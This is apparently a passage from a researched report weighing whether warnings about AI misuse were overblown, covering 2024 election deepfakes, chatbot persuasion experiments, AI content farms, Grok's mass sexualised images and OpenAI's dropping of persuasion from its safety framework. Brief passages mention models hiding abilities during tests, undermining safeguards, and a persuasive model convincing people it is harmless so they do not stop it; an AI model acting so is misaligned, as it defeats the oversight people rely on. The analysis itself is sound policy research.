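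Earlier forecasts were a little more specific about timing. In 2019 Jack Clark thought text generators might be mature enough for propaganda in one or two years. People also worried that AI fakes would disrupt the 2020 US election, but no such disruption occurred.

Some researchers doubted the warnings before the outcome was known. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that Meta's release of its language model LLaMA would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, as they later recalled in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Simon and Altay, with Hugo Mercier, also published a sceptical paper that year. In September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (Simon, McBride and Altay, 2024) criticised the "steady stream" of warnings. The US Cybersecurity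 and Infrastructure Security Agency took a similar view of election infrastructure, writing that AI would "likely not introduce new risks" in 2024 but might amplify existing ones.

The sceptics gave no odds either, and "tidal wave" is almost as vague as "Armageddon". Their forecasts were still easier to test, because the sceptics explained why they expected no wave. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that propagandists' main difficulty is reaching people, and that AI does not make this cheaper. If so, making fakes much cheaper should have little effect on how many people see them.

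Others took a middle position that hardly any outcome could have refuted. Brookings published an article arguing that many fears were overblown, but that AI might still change the media in unprecedented ways and cause real harm. Forecasts of particular tactics did better. In its other article, Brookings listed dangers including last-minute attempts to stop people voting and genuine material being dismissed as fake, both of which occurred in 2024.

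A quiet 2024 would count heavily against the people who spoke of Armageddon, and much less against those who called disruption a serious possibility.

### What researchers counted in 2024

Simon and Altay gathered counts from many countries. The table gives those with a clear total or share.

| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24 messages |
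| United Kingdom | Viral disinformation and deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| France and the EU | The same, in two elections | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Known election misinformation | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Election misinformation fact-checked on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by one organisation | 1.35%, or about 23 |

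The British and European counts come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers followed the campaigns through June and July 2024, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that an earlier study by the institute found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. The institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the US presidential campaign but still called the volume "relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

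Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in 2024 elections and judged whether each was meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a translated speech or a chatbot's mistake. They judged half of the cases, 39, not deceptive, and the most common purpose among these was campaigning. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters.

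For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they then estimated the cost of hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to produce something similar, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. People could also mislead voters with "cheap fakes", real pictures or recordings that someone has edited crudely or taken out of context. One editor cut the word "not" from a recording of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the United States, the News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes.

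This argument is good for single pictures and clips, which make up most of the database, but weaker for bulk text. Ten thousand different messages would cost $2 million without AI, at $200 each, and very little with it.

The best-known deception of 2024 shows how easy it had become to make a fake. In January, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording for a political consultant. The magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, and that the call could work only on people who believed the president was personally calling them. Nobody established how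 many voters stayed home because of it.

Governments used AI too. In Taiwan's election that January, deepfake videos promoted a false "secret history" of the outgoing president. Microsoft called the Chinese operation behind them the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) notes that the videos and the Biden call were both quickly exposed.

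The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven either of the two main falsehoods in the final weeks of the US campaign. These were the false claims that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief.

### Why cheap fakes and AI fakes changed so little

Persuading large numbers of voters is very hard by any method. Simon and Altay cite an analysis by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and the ads made only a small difference to turnout. Another team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and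 found no effect on their turnout or their opinion of the candidates.

False stories also have to compete for attention. Simon and Altay divide the predicted harm into three steps: AI must produce more misinformation, people must see it, and it must persuade them. They think the second step usually fails. Most people follow a few news sources they trust, and the internet already held far more false material than anyone could read. If propagandists produce ten times as much but their audience spends no more time reading, the average item gets a tenth of the attention.

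Kapoor and Narayanan add that political falsehoods mostly reach people who already agree with the message. These people don't demand high quality, so a crude edit or a video game clip can work as well as a deepfake. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell similarly told the UK Parliament in January 2025 that people who saw deepfakes often already held the political views they promoted, so the fakes hardened existing divisions instead of winning over undecided voters.

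On this account, distribution limits disinformation more than production does. AI can write a thousand posts in minutes, but it doesn't supply followers, advertising space or a trusted name. The influence operations that AI companies later exposed are consistent with this, since most produced plenty of text but had hardly any readers.

Distribution was not an obstacle for everyone who wanted to mislead voters, however, because a party can buy advertising and a famous politician already has millions of followers. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different study from the similarly titled one about DC Weekly, offers another explanation for their restraint. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than to attack, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

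The difficulty of reaching an audience and campaigns' fear of embarrassment could each explain why the predicted wave did not arrive in 2024, but they lead to different forecasts. Reaching an audience should remain difficult however good the technology becomes, while fear of embarrassment can disappear in one election cycle, once a few campaigns have used fakes without consequences.

### What the counts could miss

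Fact-checkers can count only the fakes that somebody notices, and a paragraph from a language model is harder to notice than an odd-looking video because it looks like any other paragraph. Russian-backed propagandists were rewriting news stories with GPT-3 in 2023, and articles like theirs would add little to most of the totals in the table. Meta's figure is also limited to posts that fact-checkers chose to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may be missing many entries, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

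The shares also measure items rather than audiences, so a fake that ten million people see counts the same as one that ten people see. CREST's *Disinformation*, a summary of research on influence operations, partly fills this gap for the United States, where it reports that direct exposure to such operations is tiny. It also warns that hardly anyone has studied operations in places at war.

Simon and Altay concede that better data are needed, but argue that a catastrophe would have left traces even in poor data. If AI had swayed huge numbers of voters, the results would have differed from the polls in ways that analysts would have noticed. This argument is convincing about large effects, though they accept that it does not rule out subtle ones.

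A small effect can still decide a close election. Suppose that five million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000. A fake reaches half a million of them and persuades one in 40 to switch from the leader to the runner-up. Those 12,500 switches change the gap by 25,000 votes and reverse the result. Only 0.25% of voters have switched, too few for a poll with a three-point margin of error to detect. The field experiments suggest that one in 40 would be an extraordinary success for an ordinary ad, but they did not test a convincing fake scandal released too late for anyone to rebut.

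Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. A pro-Russian candidate won. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, but the researchers Nadal and Jančárik argued that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both the result and the recording's popularity. No one can rerun the election without the recording, so its effect is unknown.

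Precautions may also have helped. In February 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an agreement to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. Several of them planned to block some requests, label AI-generated posts and add hidden marks to AI images, according to The New Republic. Late in the US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Warnings probably encouraged these steps, so some of the forecasters could claim to have helped prevent what they predicted.

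The popularity of cheap fakes counts against the idea that company rules were the main barrier. Nobody had restricted photo editing, and anyone determined to use AI could download a model that its maker did not control. If company rules had been the main barrier, propagandists would have turned to such models in large numbers, but they mostly reused old pictures. The case for deterrence is stronger for the Biden call. It drew a $6 million fine, which gave others a good reason not to copy it, and PolitiFact remarks that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

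The warnings also did some damage. In August 2024, a claim went viral that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd, though thousands of people had seen the crowd in person. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed that the public had been hearing for months that it should expect AI deception. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate received abuse because a retouched profile picture convinced people that he did not exist. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk of AI threats for creating an atmosphere in which such theories could spread. These are harms of a false alarm, although people might have doubted some real pictures even without the warnings.

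### Chatbots that change people's minds

Most forecasts before 2024 were about fake pictures, recordings and articles. Researchers have since found that a conversation with a chatbot is considerably more persuasive than a written message, which reopens the question of whether mass persuasion always has to be hard.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

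A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

In the study, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, though many commentators had expected it to make AI especially manipulative. Models persuaded people mainly by supplying many claims quickly, and the claims were often false. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

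Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small, freely downloadable model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as GPT-4o's in 2024. Restricting the leading companies' chatbots would therefore not stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They found that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, and by more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect remained over a month later. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025)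 noted that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

By 2026 the leading models were more persuasive in text conversations than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on the same kind of 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved it.

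| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

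These are large effects for a single conversation, but a ten-point shift in agreement does not mean that 10% of people change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's effect on what people think may be unrelated to its effect on what they do.

The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants in the contest again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before polling day, when voters are already hearing from many other sources.

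The largest difference between the laboratory and a campaign is that researchers pay participants. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. If a campaign invited a million voters to discuss politics with a chatbot, 2% agreed and one in 20 of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain 1,000 votes. Human canvassers would need 3,000 hours to hold those 20,000 conversations at nine minutes each. AI would be far cheaper, but its effect would still be limited because the other 980,000 people refused to talk to it.

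This is the sceptics' argument about attention again, and both teams led by Hackenburg accept it. The 2026 team suggests that the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. But reaching people could become easier. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without any campaign having to persuade them to start. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

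### The 2026 midterms

In elections during 2025, the Alan Turing Institute found people using AI for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. It thought some political parties were making the problem worse. A year later, American campaigns were using AI on a larger scale than anyone had recorded in 2024.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 election cycle. That puts the 2024 total below about $62,000, so low that trackers may have missed some spending. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads. Even $187 million is a small part of American campaign spending, which exceeded $15 billion in the 2024 cycle.

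The most detailed count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of researchers who track political advertising. By mid-October it had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, on which advertisers had spent at least $137 million (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). That is an average of more than $600,000 to show each ad. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that distribution is the expensive part, but well-funded campaigns could pay for it.

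AI-made ads are not necessarily deceptive, but more than 70% of the 220 carried no notice that AI had helped to make them, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing notices on a patchwork of state laws, so many of these omissions may have been legal.

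An unlabelled AI ad is not necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, and an unlabelled picture of an invented family at a kitchen table does not mislead viewers about a candidate. At the other extreme, one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times on ads that fall between the two, which placed opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Such a picture may be false but suggest a real political alliance. To measure deception, researchers would have to sort the 220 ads by the false beliefs they would give viewers, much as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the 78 cases from 2024.

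The midterms fit the view that campaigns held back in 2024 because they feared for their reputations, since they were less restrained two years later. The midterms also count against any forecast that AI would remain marginal in elections. But the sceptics mainly claimed that AI would not change many votes, and spending totals cannot test that. Election results cannot test it either, because campaigns spend most where races are already close, and AI ads ran alongside many conventional ones.

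In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign voters to see either an AI-made ad or a conventional one with the same message, then ask them some weeks later how they intended to vote. Given the record of political advertising, the difference would probably be small. An ad that fabricates a candidate's words might have a larger effect, and researchers would need to test it separately, including on voters who later learn that it was fake.

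## Which harms did the cautious fail to foresee?

Political propaganda was also one of the main abuses OpenAI prepared for when it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022), OpenAI's review of the service's first two years, concludes that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring around the dangers researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than propaganda, including producing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

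The wrong forecast also led OpenAI to take a precaution that did little good. It limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. After a pilot study of longer outputs, it concluded that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be more dangerous than long articles. Eric Zelikman had made a similar argument about two-sentence comments in 2019.

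OpenAI wrote that it had either not anticipated these abuses or not expected them to be so common. It had named spam in the GPT-2 announcement, so it foresaw spam but did not expect it to be so common. In its review, OpenAI did not report how often each abuse occurred. A spammer sending thousands of similar advertisements is easier to catch than a careful state agency, so OpenAI's cases may understate how common propaganda was.

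### Articles written to sell advertising

In 2024 Clark wrote that the most disruptive use of language models had probably been to produce low-grade content for money. OpenAI had not listed this in 2019. Its staff were trying to imagine malicious uses, and someone who fills a website with machine-written articles to earn ad revenue may not intend any harm.

Many of these sites rely on programmatic advertising, in which software places advertisements automatically. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site earns $3 per thousand views and an article gets 300 views. The article brings in 90 cents, so the site loses money if a writer charged $20 for it but profits if a model produced it for a cent. Three hundred readers are of little use to a propagandist trying to swing an election, but the site's owner can publish another thousand articles. Difficulty finding an audience limited election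 disinformation, but it is therefore much less of an obstacle for these sites.

The best-known count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. By May 2023 it had found 49 AI content farms in seven languages, some publishing hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put the total at 3,006 by 17 March 2026. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling in a year implies an average of about 125 new sites a month, so the recent rate is much higher.

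Some of that increase may come from better detection, because NewsGuard (2026) had just begun working with Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text. NewsGuard also sells its data and benefits if the problem looks large. Its total includes sites that spread propaganda, and a count of sites does not measure their readership or their share of the web. The figures are good evidence that the business has grown quickly, but they do not show how much harm it does.

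Foreseeing these sites would not necessarily have justified holding back a model. Most of the articles do little damage on their own, and a delay would only have postponed the sites. Advertisers could do more to stop them by refusing to pay, since well-known brands often fund the sites without realising it.

### Sexual images of real people

AI developers did foresee that people would make sexual images of others without their consent, because people were already doing so with face-swapping software. When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it gave access to a limited group of users and removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. It also prohibited sexual content and tried to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces.

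Stability AI, by contrast, published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, which let users switch off the safety filter. Clark thought abuse of synthetic images rose after people built simple interfaces for tools such as Stable Diffusion, though he gave no figures.

Using the websites known as nudifiers now takes almost no skill. A user signs up with an email address, uploads an ordinary portrait and gets the first few images free (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). The ten most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the European Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

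For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Of those, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women, but "associated with" is a broad category. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that placed a link to a nudifier next to their portrait or biography. The search could also have missed images posted without a name.

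### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network xAI also owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph of someone, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

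The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many were sexual. Computer Weekly reported another study by the research group AI Forensics.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images from 11 days, starting on 29 December | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
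| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

The Times figure implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and CCDH's implies about three million in 11 days. CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexual, and neither figure is a count of images made without consent. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok generated in the period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and estimated a total of about 23,000. With a sample of that size, the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

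For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made pictures rather than videos, and many were milder, but the difference in volume is enormous.

On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, the company said it would block requests to that account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. At the time, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

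This was more a failure to take precautions than a failure to foresee the harm. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Meanwhile, X was benefiting from the traffic. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

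### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of Musk's post. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, then announced that it would test Grok on X using its own accounts. Ofcom explained that sharing such images was already illegal in Britain, and that creating or requesting them also became illegal on 6 February.

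By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. Grok was reportedly still producing sexualised images even when users wrote that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission had also opened an investigation but had not reached a decision by 3 December, eleven months after the images spread.

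The EU's ban on nudifiers took effect on 2 December. It prohibits companies from putting an AI system on the market if it can create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has adequate technical safeguards. Members of the European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online.

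### Do the old restrictions look better now?

Users resented limits on early image generators, such as Stability AI's removal of sexual material from a later version of Stable Diffusion. Some of those limits now look much more reasonable. For example, OpenAI tried to stop DALL-E 2 from depicting real people, a precaution similar to the safeguards that EU law now requires.

The Grok episode doesn't show that every limit was justified. DALL-E 2's rules also prohibited political content, and sexual images of real people are not evidence for or against that rule. A ban on nude images of invented adults is harder to defend than a ban on fake nudes of a real classmate, though removing nudity from the training data may help prevent both. The case for each restriction depends on the harm it targets and on how many harmless requests it blocks.

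OpenAI's limits probably did little to stop determined abusers once anyone could download Stable Diffusion. But Stable Diffusion had been available for more than three years when Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days, and many of the people who asked Grok for sexual images had probably never taken the trouble to install a model or find a nudifier. The fall in output after X began charging suggests that even a small obstacle deterred many of them. A restriction can therefore avert a substantial share of harm (r in the rule for holding back) even when a substitute exists, provided that the substitute is less convenient.

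For people willing to look elsewhere, r remains low. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to also cover misuse of open-weight models, but a regulator cannot see what someone does with a model on a private computer.

### Ease of use, money and ability

In these cases, a tool's ease of use and potential for profit predicted harm better than the limits of a model's abilities. Content farms needed only passable text and a way to earn advertising money from it. Earlier systems could also undress people in photographs, but Grok was built into a social network where millions of people already posted pictures.

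Ease of use explains only part of what happened with Grok. People could already ask it to alter pictures before 31 December, but requests surged after Musk drew attention to the feature. The explanation is also easier to construct in hindsight, from cases where harm occurred. A fair test would include tools that were easy and profitable to misuse but caused little harm.

Election deepfakes were easy to make in 2024, and campaigns had strong reasons to deceive voters, yet researchers found no measurable effect on any national result. A political deepfake has to reach voters and change their minds before it can affect an election, whereas a sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even if only a few classmates see it and all of them know it is fake. Ease of use and incentives may therefore predict how much harmful material people will make, but not how much damage it will do.

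Hacking is a different kind of exception, because the harm depends heavily on how capable the model is. The Russian group that used Claude to steal email, for example, needed abilities that GPT-3 lacked. Criminals and spies had strong motives to break into computers long before AI. OpenAI had prepared for malware, and in 2022 it did not list malware among the abuses that had surprised it. A developer that watched only for easy and profitable misuse would have been better prepared for Grok's images, but might have missed when a model became useful to skilled attackers.

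## Did calling past caution overblown weaken later caution?

The belief that past caution was overblown could make developers less careful in three ways. They might learn from the evidence and stop guarding against harms that never appeared. They might already want looser rules because rivals are moving quickly, and use past false alarms as an excuse. Or the public and officials might stop believing warnings and put less pressure on developers to be careful.

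These explanations predict different behaviour. A developer that learns from evidence would loosen only the rules the evidence concerns, explain what it learned, and tighten them again when new evidence justifies it. A developer looking for an excuse would loosen whichever rules hinder its products, perhaps just before a launch. If people have stopped believing warnings in general, a failed forecast about elections would also make them doubt a warning about biological weapons.

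In April 2025, OpenAI decided to stop pre-release assessments of whether its models could manipulate people on a large scale. This decision is a good case for comparing the explanations.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, including persuasion. A model was critical for persuasion if it could make almost anyone act against their own interests, according to the definition Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a high rating would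 have obliged the company to act.

On 15 April OpenAI published a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped persuasion as a category. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. It kept the categories for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and mentioned its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. The table applies each criterion to persuasion, using research on elections and chatbots.

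| Criterion | Reason to think persuasion meets it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | A model that could talk almost anyone into anything could do great damage | Researchers found no measurable effect on any national result in 2024 |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the danger | Experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts opinion | Shifts in opinion may not predict what people do |
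| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mass manipulation could help to start a war or a financial panic | The route is long, and damage to democracy is hard to count in deaths or dollars |
| Net new: not possible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | Nobody could cheaply hold millions of persuasive conversations | Propagandists already had cheap fakes and paid writers |
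| Instantaneous or irremediable | People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result | Persuasion takes time, and most of its effect on opinion fades |

Persuasion by the models of early 2025 probably did not meet the severity criterion. But OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It kept tracking those areas because it expected later models to be more dangerous. By the same reasoning, it should have considered how later models could affect people's beliefs, since a model at the old critical level might well meet all five criteria.

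Mowshowitz made a similar objection. He thought the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the purpose of that rule, since society can cope with harms that it can address after they start. But he argued that a very persuasive model could convince people it was harmless, so they would see no reason to stop it. He wanted OpenAI to keep persuasion at least as a "research category", its term for dangers that it studies but does not yet track. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list, but it left persuasion off both that list and the list of dangers it tracks.

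### What replaced the category

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, lists three replacements: the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that many persuasion problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it was supporting state laws in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-made content.

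Most of these measures take effect after release. Relying on them instead of testing before release was reasonable for the influence operations that OpenAI had exposed by then, because most had few readers and the company could close the accounts. It would be a poor choice for a model whose weights OpenAI published, because testing beforehand would be the company's only chance to learn that it should not publish them.

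Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". An outside safety researcher, quoted anonymously in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), found the change reasonable and said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

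Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, called the decision hubris. She argued that it ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. This is a good argument for protecting those groups, but it mostly doesn't support including persuasion in a framework for risks that could kill thousands of people.

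Oren Etzioni, who had questioned in 2019 whether the fanfare over GPT-2 was warranted, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. His earlier doubts had evidently not made him dismiss later dangers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on those risks.

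### Did OpenAI cite a past false alarm?

OpenAI mentions neither GPT-2 nor the 2024 elections in its explanation for dropping persuasion or in the matching entry in its list of changes. It says that a year of research and deployment had given it "greater clarity" about which risks to prioritise. That year included the American election, so the quiet outcome may have influenced the decision.

The other changes, which loosened some rules and tightened others, fit the idea that OpenAI was learning from evidence rather than giving up on caution. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the new version, thought the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons had become stronger. OpenAI also began studying whether models could hide their abilities during tests or undermine the safeguards placed on them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible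 but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which made the framework a weak commitment.

A developer that had dropped persuasion because of evidence should have reconsidered it after the later experiments on persuasive chatbots. OpenAI did return to the subject in May 2026, when it introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it met new legal requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which explicitly includes election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

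The document did little to restore the old tests. OpenAI set out three tiers of ability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". OpenAI still preferred monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. The law seems to have brought the category back in name, but the company's view of how to handle it changed little.

### Who has to prove what?

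In March 2025, the month before OpenAI dropped persuasion, Miles Brundage complained that the company's new account of GPT-2 implied that any delay would require overwhelming evidence of danger. According to Nolan, he saw in it an attitude of "otherwise, just keep shipping", which he called very dangerous for advanced AI.

OpenAI's later documents contradict this fear, at least for the dangers the company tracks. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI accepted that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. In its 2026 governance document, it said it had treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach requires evidence that a model is safe, rather than evidence that it is dangerous, much as OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 did in 2019.

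For persuasion, however, the burden of proof now falls on anyone who thinks a model is dangerous. OpenAI does not have to test that the model is safe before release, so it will usually learn of a problem when someone misuses the model. Brundage's worry therefore describes OpenAI's treatment of persuasion fairly well, but not its policy as a whole. Nothing in the framework shows that the retelling of GPT-2's history led OpenAI to treat persuasion differently.

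Robert Trager objected that learning from release, which is supposed to replace early caution, works poorly when models differ greatly. He also told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible justifications for future actions that did not match its earlier standards, and had not shown that the new standards were better.

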